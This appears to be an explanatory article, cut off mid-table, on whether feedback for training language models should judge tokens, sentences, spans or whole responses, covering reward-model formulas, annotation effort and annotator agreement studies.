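# Token, sentence or whole response: choosing the unit of feedback for long language model outputs

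## What is a feedback unit, and where does it enter training?

Developers correct language models partly by collecting judgments, from people or other models, on text the models have written. A feedback unit is the piece of text that one judgment covers. It may be a word, a sentence, a factual claim or the whole answer. The choice of unit matters more as answers get longer, because a long answer can be almost entirely good but wrong in one place.

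Suppose someone asks a chatbot which gases make up the Earth's atmosphere and gets a four-paragraph reply. The reply correctly ranks nitrogen first and oxygen second and explains how gravity holds the air in place, but it also contains the sentence "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide." In dry air, the third most common gas is argon. (This example expands a shorter one in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023).) A reviewer who notices the mistake could mark the words "carbon dioxide" as wrong, or flag the sentence as false without saying which word is at fault. The reviewer could also rate the whole reply, perhaps as four out of five or as worse than another reply, but that rating wouldn't show where the mistake is.

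### From judgments to a changed model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes those probabilities. The standard way of doing this with human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out as a short sequence of stages:

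1. Developers fine-tune a model on example questions and answers, so that it replies to a prompt and does not merely continue the text.
2. The model generates several responses to each of many prompts, and people judge them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to give any new response a numerical score.
4. The first model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so.

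This recipe follows InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built with about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for the first stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no further human labels. For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine complete responses. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

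To get from "this one is better" to a score, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score $r$, the probability that a judge picks the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$ for prompt $x$ becomes

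$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

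If the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, it gives the human choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response two points higher instead, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is much larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Both scores in this formula belong to complete responses. The reward model usually computes its score from its internal state at the last token. If our reviewer prefers a reply that names argon, the loss pushes that reply's score up and the other reply's score down. The reward model can learn only from patterns across many other pairs whether the reason was the false gas, the tone or the length.

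The reinforcement learning stage then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so without the penalty, training tends to produce high-scoring text that reads badly.

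Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as replacing the explicit reward model with an implicit difference in reward.

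### The unit judged, the unit rewarded and the unit updated

The choice of unit enters this process at three points. The **unit judged** is the piece of text that a person or an automated judge evaluates. The **unit rewarded** is the piece of text that gets a numerical score in training. The **unit updated** is the piece of text whose probability the training algorithm raises or lowers by one shared amount. The unit judged and the unit rewarded can differ, but in InstructGPT both were the whole response, since contractors judged whole responses and the reward model scored them.

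*S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes a training method that starts from preferences over whole responses. An algorithm divides the reward for a response among its sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, so tokens get rewards although nobody judged them individually. Feedback can also be more detailed than the reward used in training. An automated checker might split the atmosphere reply into twenty claims and find nineteen of them correct. If the developer averages those verdicts into a single reward of 0.95, the information about which claim was false is lost before training starts.

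Wu and colleagues' own experiment has a subtler mismatch between the unit judged and the unit rewarded. Their workers marked error spans wherever they saw a problem. When two workers marked the same 300 examples, the exact boundaries of their spans seldom matched, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore attached the factual reward to sentences, the relevance reward to sub-sentences, and the completeness reward to the whole answer. This system differs from ordinary preference training in the unit judged, the unit rewarded, and the use of three reward models instead of one, so a better result could come from any of these differences.

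The unit updated is the hardest of the three to see, but mathematics training illustrates it well. A program can check the final answer, so each response gets one reward, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if not. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same problem and computes an advantage for each, meaning how much better it did than expected. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, those two each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. Every token in a correct response gets the same 1.73, including tokens in steps that contributed nothing to the answer.

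The algorithm multiplies this advantage by the importance ratio, which is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It also stops learning from text whose ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. GRPO computes the ratio for each token separately. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios over the complete response, which makes the response the "optimization unit", a term from *Workflow-R1* (2026). *SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes one ratio for each segment between line breaks. All the ratios equal one right after sampling, so the three methods do the same thing at first, then diverge as the algorithm takes further steps on the same batch of responses.

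All three methods use the same judging and reward, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the unit updated. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report average scores over five mathematics benchmarks of 43.0 for GRPO, 44.4 for GSPO and 45.5 for segment ratios alone. This is weak evidence for the middle-sized unit, because most of the gain over GSPO comes from one benchmark of 83 questions, where it amounts to about four more correct answers, and because the researchers selected the best score each method reached on these same benchmarks during training.

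The advantage can also vary within a response. CorVer, the method in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), uses a text corpus to derive a reward for each sentence. It gives every token the reward of its sentence, added to two rewards for the whole response. In the atmosphere reply, the carbon dioxide sentence could then get a lower advantage than its neighbours. That lower advantage would apply to the harmless words "the third most common gas" as well as the wrong ones. If the sentence reward has zero weight, all tokens in a response share one advantage again.

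### Units between the token and the response

Most of the units that researchers use lie somewhere between a token and a response. The table places them in the atmosphere reply.

| Unit | In the atmosphere reply | What sets its boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "carbon" | The model's vocabulary |
| Span | "carbon dioxide" | The annotator, who may mark one word or several sentences |
| Sub-sentence | A clause between two commas | Punctuation inside the sentence |
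| Sentence | "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide." | Punctuation rules or a trained splitter |
| Paragraph | The passage on composition | Line breaks |
| Claim | Carbon dioxide is the third most common gas in the Earth's atmosphere | A person or model that extracts and restates it |
| Response | All four paragraphs | The start and end of the output |

The names are less settled than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues split text into sub-sentences at commas and semicolons, whereas a "subsentence" in Yang and colleagues' work runs from one line break to the next, which in ordinary prose would be a paragraph. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use a trained splitter to find sentences because a full stop may belong to a decimal number or a line of code. They favour the sentence as a compromise,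 because a single token often has no clear meaning to score, while one score per response gives the algorithm very little information. Researchers often reward steps in reasoning tasks, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that someone first has to decide what counts as a step.

Unlike the other units, a claim is not a stretch of text. One sentence can contain several claims, and a claim may need words from an earlier sentence to make sense. For example, "the third most common gas" is unclear without the earlier words that specify where. Applying a verdict on a claim to particular tokens therefore requires first mapping the claim back to the words that expressed it.

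### Why the whole response became the default

Despite this range, reward models are still usually trained on choices between two complete responses, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. The practice of comparing pairs predates chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better one. The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also found that the system learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, partly because raters of very short clips spent much of their time working out what was going on.

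Comparisons also map naturally to probabilistic choice models, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and they are cheap to gather. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses at once to collect pairs faster. Meta's team, in *Llama 2* (2023), chose two-way comparisons mainly because these let them cover the widest variety of prompts. They gathered more than a million comparisons and left other schemes to future work. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that simpler feedback formats are often easier to collect and train on but contain less information.

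Most of these are reasons to compare rather than to score, which is a separate question from whether to judge wholes or parts. In practice the two questions are linked, because two responses to one prompt always make a pair, while the fourth sentence of one response usually has no counterpart in the other. A team that wants comparisons therefore ends up judging whole responses almost by default. Of these arguments, only the one from the 2017 work on video clips rests on an experiment with units of different sizes. Lambert lists token-level and other fine-grained feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. These give a richer signal, he notes, but make data collection more complicated. He also considers it an open question whether pairwise choices capture people's preferences as intended.

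## What can a person express with each unit?

Here is an answer written to be bad in five ways. The question was how to roast a chicken that is still frozen.

1. Roasting a chicken really isn't difficult, so there's no need to panic.
2. As most people know, you first rinse the raw bird under the tap to make it safe to handle.
3. Then you simply put it in the oven at 190 °C and keep it covered with foil the whole time.
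4. The chicken is ready, believe it or not, when the thickest part of the meat reaches 47 °C.
5. Obviously, you leave it uncovered throughout so that the skin can brown.
6. Then let it rest for fifteen minutes before carving, if you can manage to wait that long.

The number in sentence 4 is wrong, because chicken needs to reach about 74 °C. Sentence 2 is false, because rinsing a raw bird spreads bacteria around the kitchen. The answer never mentions thawing, or that a frozen bird needs much longer in the oven. Sentences 3 and 5 contradict each other, although either would be reasonable advice alone. The tone is condescending throughout.

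The table compares three ways of recording these flaws. The marks and flags include no comment and mean only "bad". The vote is a choice between this answer and another.

| Flaw | Marks on words | Flags on sentences | Vote on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Records the exact place; loses the right figure | Records sentence 4; loses which part is wrong, so the advice to check the thickest part looks bad too | May count against the answer; loses the place and the figure |
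| False sentence | Records a run of words, none of which is the mistake alone | Records the right sentence; loses the reason | May count against the answer; loses which sentence |
| Missing point | Records nothing, as there is no word to mark | Records nothing, or blames a sentence that is true | May count against the answer; loses what was missing |
| Contradiction | Records "covered" and "uncovered"; loses the link between them | Records two bad sentences; loses that either could stay | May count against the answer; loses both places |
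| Condescending tone | Records scattered phrases such as "obviously"; loses that they grate because there are so many | Records six bad sentences; loses that the facts in some are fine | May count against the answer; loses that tone was the trouble |

Sentence flags do worse here than they appear to in any single row. A careful judge would flag sentence 2 as false and sentence 4 for its temperature, but would also have to flag all six sentences for tone. The answer would therefore get the same flags as one made up of six false sentences.

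### Are tokens too small to judge?

Researchers who favour larger units often argue that a token carries too little meaning to judge. Qiu and colleagues add that even human annotators find token labels difficult and often subjective, but report no annotation study to support this. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, note that the tokens of Meta's Llama 3.1 include "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose contribution to a text depends on the letters that follow. A reward model usually processes text from left to right, so it has to score such a fragment before processing the rest of the word. In one example, a token-level reward model gave a high score to only some of the letters in "meditation". In another, it kept rewarding tokens in a repeated sentence.

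Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* that token rewards are often noisier than whole-response rewards, with ten to a hundred times the variance.

All this evidence concerns reward models, but a person who marks "47" in the chicken answer has read the sentence around it and probably the whole reply. The number means nothing alone, but in sentence 4 it determines whether the meal is safe. The same goes for the "50" in a 50 mg dose that should have been 5 mg, or for a "not" that reverses an instruction. For corrections like these, a word is the most precise unit available. Marking words fails when the decisive word is missing. If an answer about a medicine leaves the "not" out of "do not take this with alcohol", there is no wrong word to mark.

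Experiments on mathematics confirm that single tokens can decide an answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) had a model continue wrong solutions 64 times from each token. It called a token critical if none of its continuations reached the right answer and fewer than 5% did from any later token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) started from correct solutions and called a token critical if every reasonable alternative led to a wrong answer. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), the model was much less certain at decisive tokens than elsewhere.

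However, *Critical Tokens Matter* also reports that the critical token is not always the visible mistake. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for an earlier point, the first token at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. In most of the settings that allowed a comparison, restarting just before this drop rescued more solutions than restarting just before the critical token. So a single token can matter, at least where a program can check the answer. A human judge would have difficulty finding that token, because the word that looks wrong may come after the one that caused the failure.

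People who can choose how much text to mark don't seem to choose single words very often. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to highlight whatever they liked or disliked in long answers based on a source document. The 1,448 highlights covered about 115,000 words, an average of roughly 80 words, or several sentences, each. A few very long highlights could have raised that average.

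### Flaws that belong to no single sentence

Larger marks don't solve the problem of the missing advice on thawing. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) faces the same problem because its training method identifies which tokens are responsible for meeting or breaking each requirement in an instruction. A language model prepares the training labels by first sorting requirements into global and local ones. Tone, length and overall structure are global, so every token counts as relevant. A required element is local, so only the tokens that express it are relevant, and none are if the response lacks it. In the chicken answer, every token would count as relevant to the condescension, but no token would count as relevant to the missing advice.

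In both of these cases, the token-level part of the method contributes nothing to training. The method gives token $t$ a reward $r_t = s\,p_t$, where $s$ is $+1$ if the response meets the requirement and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $p_t$ is the token's relevance, from 0 to 1. It then computes an advantage as GRPO does, except that it compares each token with the other tokens of the same response. Every reward is $-1$ if all tokens are fully relevant to the bad tone, and 0 if none are relevant to the missing advice. Either way, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The method therefore also uses a score for the whole response, with twice the weight of the token-level part.

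The researchers also tried a simpler labelling scheme, which told the language model to pick out the most specific passages even where the whole response seemed relevant. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the resulting model met all the requirements of 30.95% of prompts, compared with 34.69% when trained with the global and local categories and 32.99% with the whole-response score alone. On this test, linking every requirement to specific passages was therefore worse than linking none. The comparison covers only one model, and the simpler scheme beat the whole-response score on two of the other three tests.

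Human annotators can record an omission if the scheme gives them a way to mark it. In one translation study, they could not mark omissions. For *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book summaries, annotators marked a passage and attached a question about what was unclear or missing, such as a character's motive. A judge of the chicken answer could mark "put it in the oven" and ask "While it's still frozen?" *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) uses the category "Misleading" for a statement that is technically true but leaves out something important. Both methods need a passage close to where the missing information belongs. If an answer about painkillers never mentions allergies, a judge could mark almost any sentence, and two judges might well pick different ones.

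To mark a contradiction, a person has to select two passages and link them. *SNaC* (2022), a scheme for marking errors in summaries of stories, does this for repetition by having the annotator mark the repeated passage and then the earlier one it repeats. The same method would connect sentences 3 and 5 of the chicken answer. A problem with the order of sentences is harder to mark. If sentence 6 came first, the answer would tell the reader to rest the chicken before explaining how to cook it, but each sentence would be as true or false as before. Flagging sentence 6 would then mark good advice as an error, when only its position is wrong.

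Tone can be spread even more widely across a response. If a response uses "obviously" or "simply" six times, a judge who looks at one sentence at a time may accept every use, because a single one would hardly bother anyone. An interface that presents one claim at a time is even less suited to judging tone, because the extracted claims leave it out.

Scoring every sentence on several qualities only partly avoids these problems. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, had a language model score each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. They chose sentences because longer segments would hide differences in quality and shorter ones would be hard to assess. They also note, however, that completeness generally rises as a response covers more, while clarity tends to fall as it grows longer and more redundant. The completeness score for a sixth sentence therefore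 depends on what the first five covered. Wu and colleagues avoided this by applying their completeness reward to the whole answer.

### What a single vote mixes together

A vote on the whole answer can take account of all five flaws, including those that can't be tied to a particular place in the text, but it combines them into one judgment. Suppose a judge compares the chicken answer with a rival, and each of the five points favors one or the other. There are 32 possible patterns, but the vote has only two outcomes. If the rival gives the right temperature in an even ruder tone and wins, the judge may have put safety before manners, or may not have noticed the tone. Training on that vote can also reward the rudeness because, as Li, He and colleagues point out, a preferred response may contain poor sentences.

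Scoring the five points separately helps only if the scores stay separate. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes two common ways of combining them. One gives a response the share of requirements that it meets. A version of the chicken answer that corrects only the temperature would score one out of five, and so would a version that corrects only the tone, so the score doesn't show which was corrected. The other gives credit only if the response meets every requirement, so both versions would score zero, the same as the original.

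Adding a category or a short reason to a mark restores much of this information. The marks in the table above mean only "bad", so a mark on "believe it or not, when the thickest part of the meat reaches 47 °C" could be a complaint about the tone, the number or the use of a thermometer. In Scarecrow, the scheme described in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), annotators select the smallest passage that contains a problem, down to one word. They choose one of ten error types, rate the severity and explain their reasoning. If a passage has two problems, they mark it twice. In the chicken answer, a judge could mark "47" as a serious factual error and "believe it or not" as a minor problem of style.

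CH-Wang and colleagues ran a pilot study in which annotators explained their marks in their own words, then used it to develop 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, including factual errors, an unsuitable tone, incompleteness and one-sidedness. Annotators ticked 3.8 reasons per highlight on average. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, whereas picking one of 19 reasons can carry up to 4.2 bits, or less if some reasons are much more common than others. Annotators could also mark the same words as both liked and disliked, for example to praise the content and criticise the style.

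Even with the category "factually wrong", a judge can only supply the number 74 by writing a reason or correcting the text. Categories also don't help locate flaws that have no specific place in the text, which may be why CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators what they liked and disliked about each response as a whole.

### Where to cut the text

Annotators who can highlight any span of text set their own boundaries. Every other scheme whose units are larger than a token but smaller than the whole response needs a rule for dividing the text, and that rule can change the annotators' judgments.

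The simplest rule is to split at punctuation. This works on the chicken answer but would cut "74.5 °C" in two, and it can split computer code in the wrong places too. The results also depend on which punctuation marks count. Yin and colleagues compared several units in training, and their "sentences" ended at commas and colons as well as full stops. Under that rule, the first unit of sentence 5 would be the word "Obviously". They found that sentence rewards did not generally improve on whole-response rewards, but this finding is more about clauses than sentences. Cutting at commas can also reverse a verdict. Li, Xiong and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." The whole sentence is true, but the part before the comma is false.

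A learned segmenter predicts where sentences end from the text around each possible boundary. Qiu and colleagues used one called SaT, but it still produced some very long sentences. They split any sentence over a maximum length at line breaks, semicolons, commas and similar marks, which brought back part of the punctuation problem. They also had to match the boundaries to tokens, since one token can contain several characters and a boundary may fall inside it.

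Other methods try to divide text by meaning. For *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of feedback on student essays, two graduate students divided the comments into self-contained statements, each about one aspect of the writing. A statement could be part of a sentence or span several. Sentence 4 of the chicken answer would contain at least two statements, one about where to measure and one about the temperature, and a judge could accept the first and reject the second.

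Yin and colleagues automate the search for meaningful units by measuring how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Within a phrase the next token is often easy to predict, while the start of a new phrase is harder. Their measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. A new segment begins wherever $H$ exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, six equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 1.79, just enough for a cut. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 produced shorter segments and a weaker model, which the researchers attribute to segments with less complete meanings.

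Li, Xiong and colleagues cut wherever the reward changes sharply from one token to the next. They justify this with a formula for the total error when a response has $K$ segments:

$$\text{error} = K c^2 + \sum_{j}\sum_{i \in G_j}(d_i - m_j)^2.$$

Here $c^2$ is the noise added by each segment, $d_i$ is the reward that token $i$ deserves, and $m_j$ is the reward shared by all tokens in segment $G_j$. The first term grows with every extra cut, and the second grows when good and bad tokens share a segment. In a six-token example, the first four tokens deserve $+1$, the last two deserve $-1$, $c^2 = 0.5$, and each segment receives the average reward its tokens deserve. A single segment gives an error of 5.83, six one-token segments give 3, and one cut after the fourth token gives 1.

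The formula explains why a middle-sized unit can work better than either extreme, but only if the response is cut in the right places. The method chooses those places using the same token rewards that the researchers consider too noisy to train on. To reduce the effect of the noise, they used separate thresholds for entering and leaving a positive segment, so that small fluctuations would not create new segments.

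Even sentences may be too small. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that cutting at tokens or sentences breaks up a line of reasoning, and instead cuts at blank lines so that each paragraph contains a complete step. For example, a proof by contradiction might begin with "Suppose the square root of two is a fraction." The assumption is false, but the proof needs it, and a judge who saw only this sentence might flag it.

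Han and colleagues tested their argument on a model with 7 billion parameters that solves mathematics problems with diagrams. Their method adjusts GRPO by giving more weight to the parts of a solution that relate most closely to important regions of the diagram. They compared three sizes of part on two benchmarks:

| Unit that receives a weight | MathVerse (%) | MathVision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 45.94 | 28.29 |
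| Token | 46.21 | 26.64 |
| Sentence | 47.11 | 26.64 |
| Paragraph | 47.56 | 29.28 |

Paragraphs did best on both, and on MathVision the smaller units did worse than no weighting at all. The MathVision scores are consistent with the benchmark's short version, which has 304 questions. If that version was used, paragraphs beat sentences by eight correct answers. Broken reasoning is only one possible explanation. The weights come from automated similarity scores averaged over each unit, and longer units average out more of the noise. The units also share a fixed total weight, so if the researchers used the same formula throughout, splitting a solution into hundreds of tokens would have made all the weights nearly equal. A person who judges one sentence while seeing the rest of the solution would face neither problem.

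## How long does each unit take to judge, and do annotators agree?

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), an early study of translation, measured how long it takes to mark words and how far annotators agree. Ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100 by rewriting them, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

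Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, an average of 42 seconds more. When the annotators had a choice, they marked 62% of the time, yet six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting. The approach they described most often was to choose by error type. People who did this marked wrong words, because that saved looking up a replacement, and rewrote sentences with words missing or in the wrong order, because a mark can't show either problem. Several asked for a way to mark gaps.

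Correcting also led to over-editing, or changing text that was already acceptable. Annotators left 273 sentences unmarked in the marking task, about 26% of the total, but only 3 unchanged in the correcting task, although the translations were of similar quality. One sentence, "It was a thick forest", was translated as "Es war ein dicker Wald", using a word for "thick" that suits a book better than a forest. The annotator fixed that word but also replaced "Es war", which was fine, with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". A model trained on this correction learns the annotator's stylistic preference along with the right word. Annotators also missed some real errors. In one case, the machine had garbled the name of a piece of software, and the corrected version kept the wrong name, presumably because the sentence read smoothly.

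Annotation time also depends on what the annotator has to record. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two schemes for marking errors in translated paragraphs. Both asked for the severity of each error. One also asked for each error's category, while the other asked for a score from 0 to 100 for the whole paragraph. The typical annotator took 49 seconds per paragraph with the category scheme and 34 seconds with the score scheme. Specialists in error marking used the first scheme and other translators or bilingual people used the second, so some of the difference may come from the annotators.

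Longer texts take longer to judge mainly because there is more to read and check. The crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* spent 129 seconds on texts of about 118 words, which they had to compare with the source data. Wu and colleagues' workers needed about six minutes per item, whether they were marking errors or comparing whole answers. Marking errors is much faster than correcting them because it saves typing, but it doesn't save reading. The fivefold difference for single sentences may therefore not hold for a long answer that needs fact-checking.

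### How agreement is measured

A simple percentage makes agreement look too high when most of the text is fine. Suppose two people each flag 10 of 100 sentences as false, and four of those sentences are the same. They agree on 88 sentences, namely the four that both flagged and the 84 that neither did. If each had flagged ten sentences at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

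$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if their judgments were paired at random. In the example, they disagree on 12 sentences and random pairing would give about 18 disagreements, so alpha is about a third. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. With numerical ratings, the usual version squares the difference between two scores, so small differences add little to the disagreement. Cohen's kappa is a similar measure for two annotators.

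Kreutzer and colleagues found an alpha of 0.54 between people who corrected sentences but only 0.20 between people who marked them. When annotators repeated 15 sentences, their agreement with themselves was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for marks. To compare the two tasks, the researchers reduced every annotation to the share of words in the sentence that were marked or changed, so if one person marked only the first word and another marked only the last, they would count as agreeing completely. The low alpha for marks therefore means that people disagreed about how much of each sentence was wrong. The formula may account for part of the gap, because when most sentences have few marks or none, the expected disagreement $D_e$ is small, and a difference of one or two words lowers alpha considerably.

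Measuring agreement on location is harder. Alpha and kappa in their usual form need a fixed list of items, and people who mark text freely create their own items. Researchers often measure how much the marks overlap instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the characters that two people marked, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose one judge of the chicken answer marks "47" and another marks "reaches 47 °C". The marks contain 2 and 13 characters and share 2, so the score is 4/15, or 0.27. A looser measure that counts any overlap as agreement would give 1, and one that requires identical boundaries would give 0, even though both judges found the same error.

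Judges almost never mark exactly the same boundaries because an error can usually be marked in more than one way. Sentence 4 of the chicken answer has 18 words, and 34 runs of consecutive words in it include "47". One judge might include the verb because it connects the number to the meat, while another might mark the whole clause because a reader would have to replace it. Wu and colleagues' workers had the same trouble with boundaries.

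The overlap score F1 doesn't correct for chance, and it gives no credit for text that both people rightly left unmarked. Gamma adapts alpha to marks placed anywhere in the text. It finds the best pairing of two people's marks, then penalises differences in position and category. But gamma is undefined if one person marks nothing, which is the right response to a text without errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* therefore reports a separate score of $1/(1+n)$ in that case, where $n$ is the number of marks the other person made.

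*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) studied translation using texts that were mostly several sentences or paragraphs long. The table shows agreement between human annotators, measured by F1 score, on two public collections. The 2023 annotators used detailed error categories, and the 2025 annotators used the simpler scheme from *Error Span Annotation*.

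| What two annotators had to agree on | 2023 texts | 2025 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks that share at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| The characters marked | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A major error | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| A minor error | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| That the text has no errors | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Agreement on marks for missing text, which the simpler scheme allows, was only 0.20. The two collections differ in languages and annotators as well as scheme, so we can't tell from the columns which scheme is better. But in both collections, annotators agreed more about major errors than minor ones.

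Almaghout and colleagues also calculated alpha for the overall quality scores. Nearly all their results were below 0.667, which by a common convention is too low for even tentative conclusions, though the researchers doubt that this threshold is realistic for the task. Translations into Egyptian Arabic were an exception, with an alpha above 0.90. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on these because about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, a flaw that affected the whole text, and the instructions clearly said to give any text in the wrong variety a score of zero.

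Marks on chatbot answers can be just as inconsistent. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team building a detector for false statements in model outputs hand-marked the English validation texts, which are used to check a system before the final test. Agreement with the official marks was measured as the amount of text both sides marked divided by the amount either side marked. It averaged 0.43, and even the team's best annotator reached only 0.48. The team lacked the exact reference texts and may have used different guidelines, so these scores partly reflect a difference in the task.

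### Disagreement and missed errors

Two annotators' marks can have low overlap even when the annotators agree, because each may miss errors that the other notices. Suppose an answer contains ten errors, and both annotators would accept all ten if someone pointed them out, but each notices only five, at random. On average they will have 2.5 errors in common, which gives an F1 score of 0.5 if they mark each error in the same way.

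Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, separated the two cases by asking professional translators to review existing marks. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and didn't know whether the existing ones were their own, a colleague's or a machine's. The figures below are percentages of the original marks, for Chinese to English and English to German.

| Whose marks the translator reviewed | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | Added |
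|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 81 and 83 | 8 and 6 | 11 and 10 | 30 and 41 |
| A colleague's | 62 and 67 | 13 and 12 | 25 and 21 | 59 and 55 |

Even when the translators reviewed their own work, they added many more error marks than they removed. The F1 score between two translators' first attempts was only 0.31 to 0.35, but when they reviewed their colleagues' marks, they kept or adjusted at least three-quarters of them. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from missed errors. After both translators' work had a second pass, the score rose to between 0.36 and 0.39.

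Reviewers may also accept a mark just because it is there. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false marks on words that none of the three original annotators had criticised. The translators reviewing the marks kept 13% of the false ones in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one person kept 79%. Agreement with a colleague's marks is therefore somewhat weaker than the table shows.

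Kocmi and colleagues found similar gaps when specialists repeated the same task after two months. The specialists marked an error that overlapped with one of their own earlier marks in only about 30% of cases. In another test, the researchers replaced part of a translation with random words. Annotators using the simpler scheme marked the nonsense only 56% of the time, but they gave the damaged text a lower overall score than the original 86% of the time, so many had evidently noticed the damage and recorded it only in the score. Annotators using the detailed scheme, which had no separate overall score, marked the nonsense 76% of the time.

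Some marks are wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* checked 108 marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. It judged 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 incorrect. Another 17 were on real problems but had the wrong category, and 7 were impossible to decide.

Missed errors are a particular problem for training because a developer has to decide how to treat words the annotator left unmarked. Rewarding an unmarked word is reasonable if the annotator read and approved it, but if the annotator overlooked an error, the reward teaches the model to repeat it. A vote on the whole response avoids this mistake, but only because it contains no information about individual words.

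### What the location of a mark added in training

Despite the low agreement, Kreutzer and colleagues' marks were useful for training. They took a small translation model and continued its training on about 1,000 annotated sentences. From the corrections, the model learned to produce the rewritten sentence. For the marks, training maximised

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the English sentence and the German text so far. The weight $\delta_t$ was 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one, so training made the first kind more probable and the second less so.

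The researchers also tested three variations. One used a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as making all the marks. Another marked each word at random with probability one half. The third reduced the human annotations to one weight per sentence, so all words in a sentence counted equally. The table compares the translations with human reference translations using BLEU and METEOR, which measure similarity (higher is better), and TER, which measures the editing needed to match the reference (lower is better).

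| Training data | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
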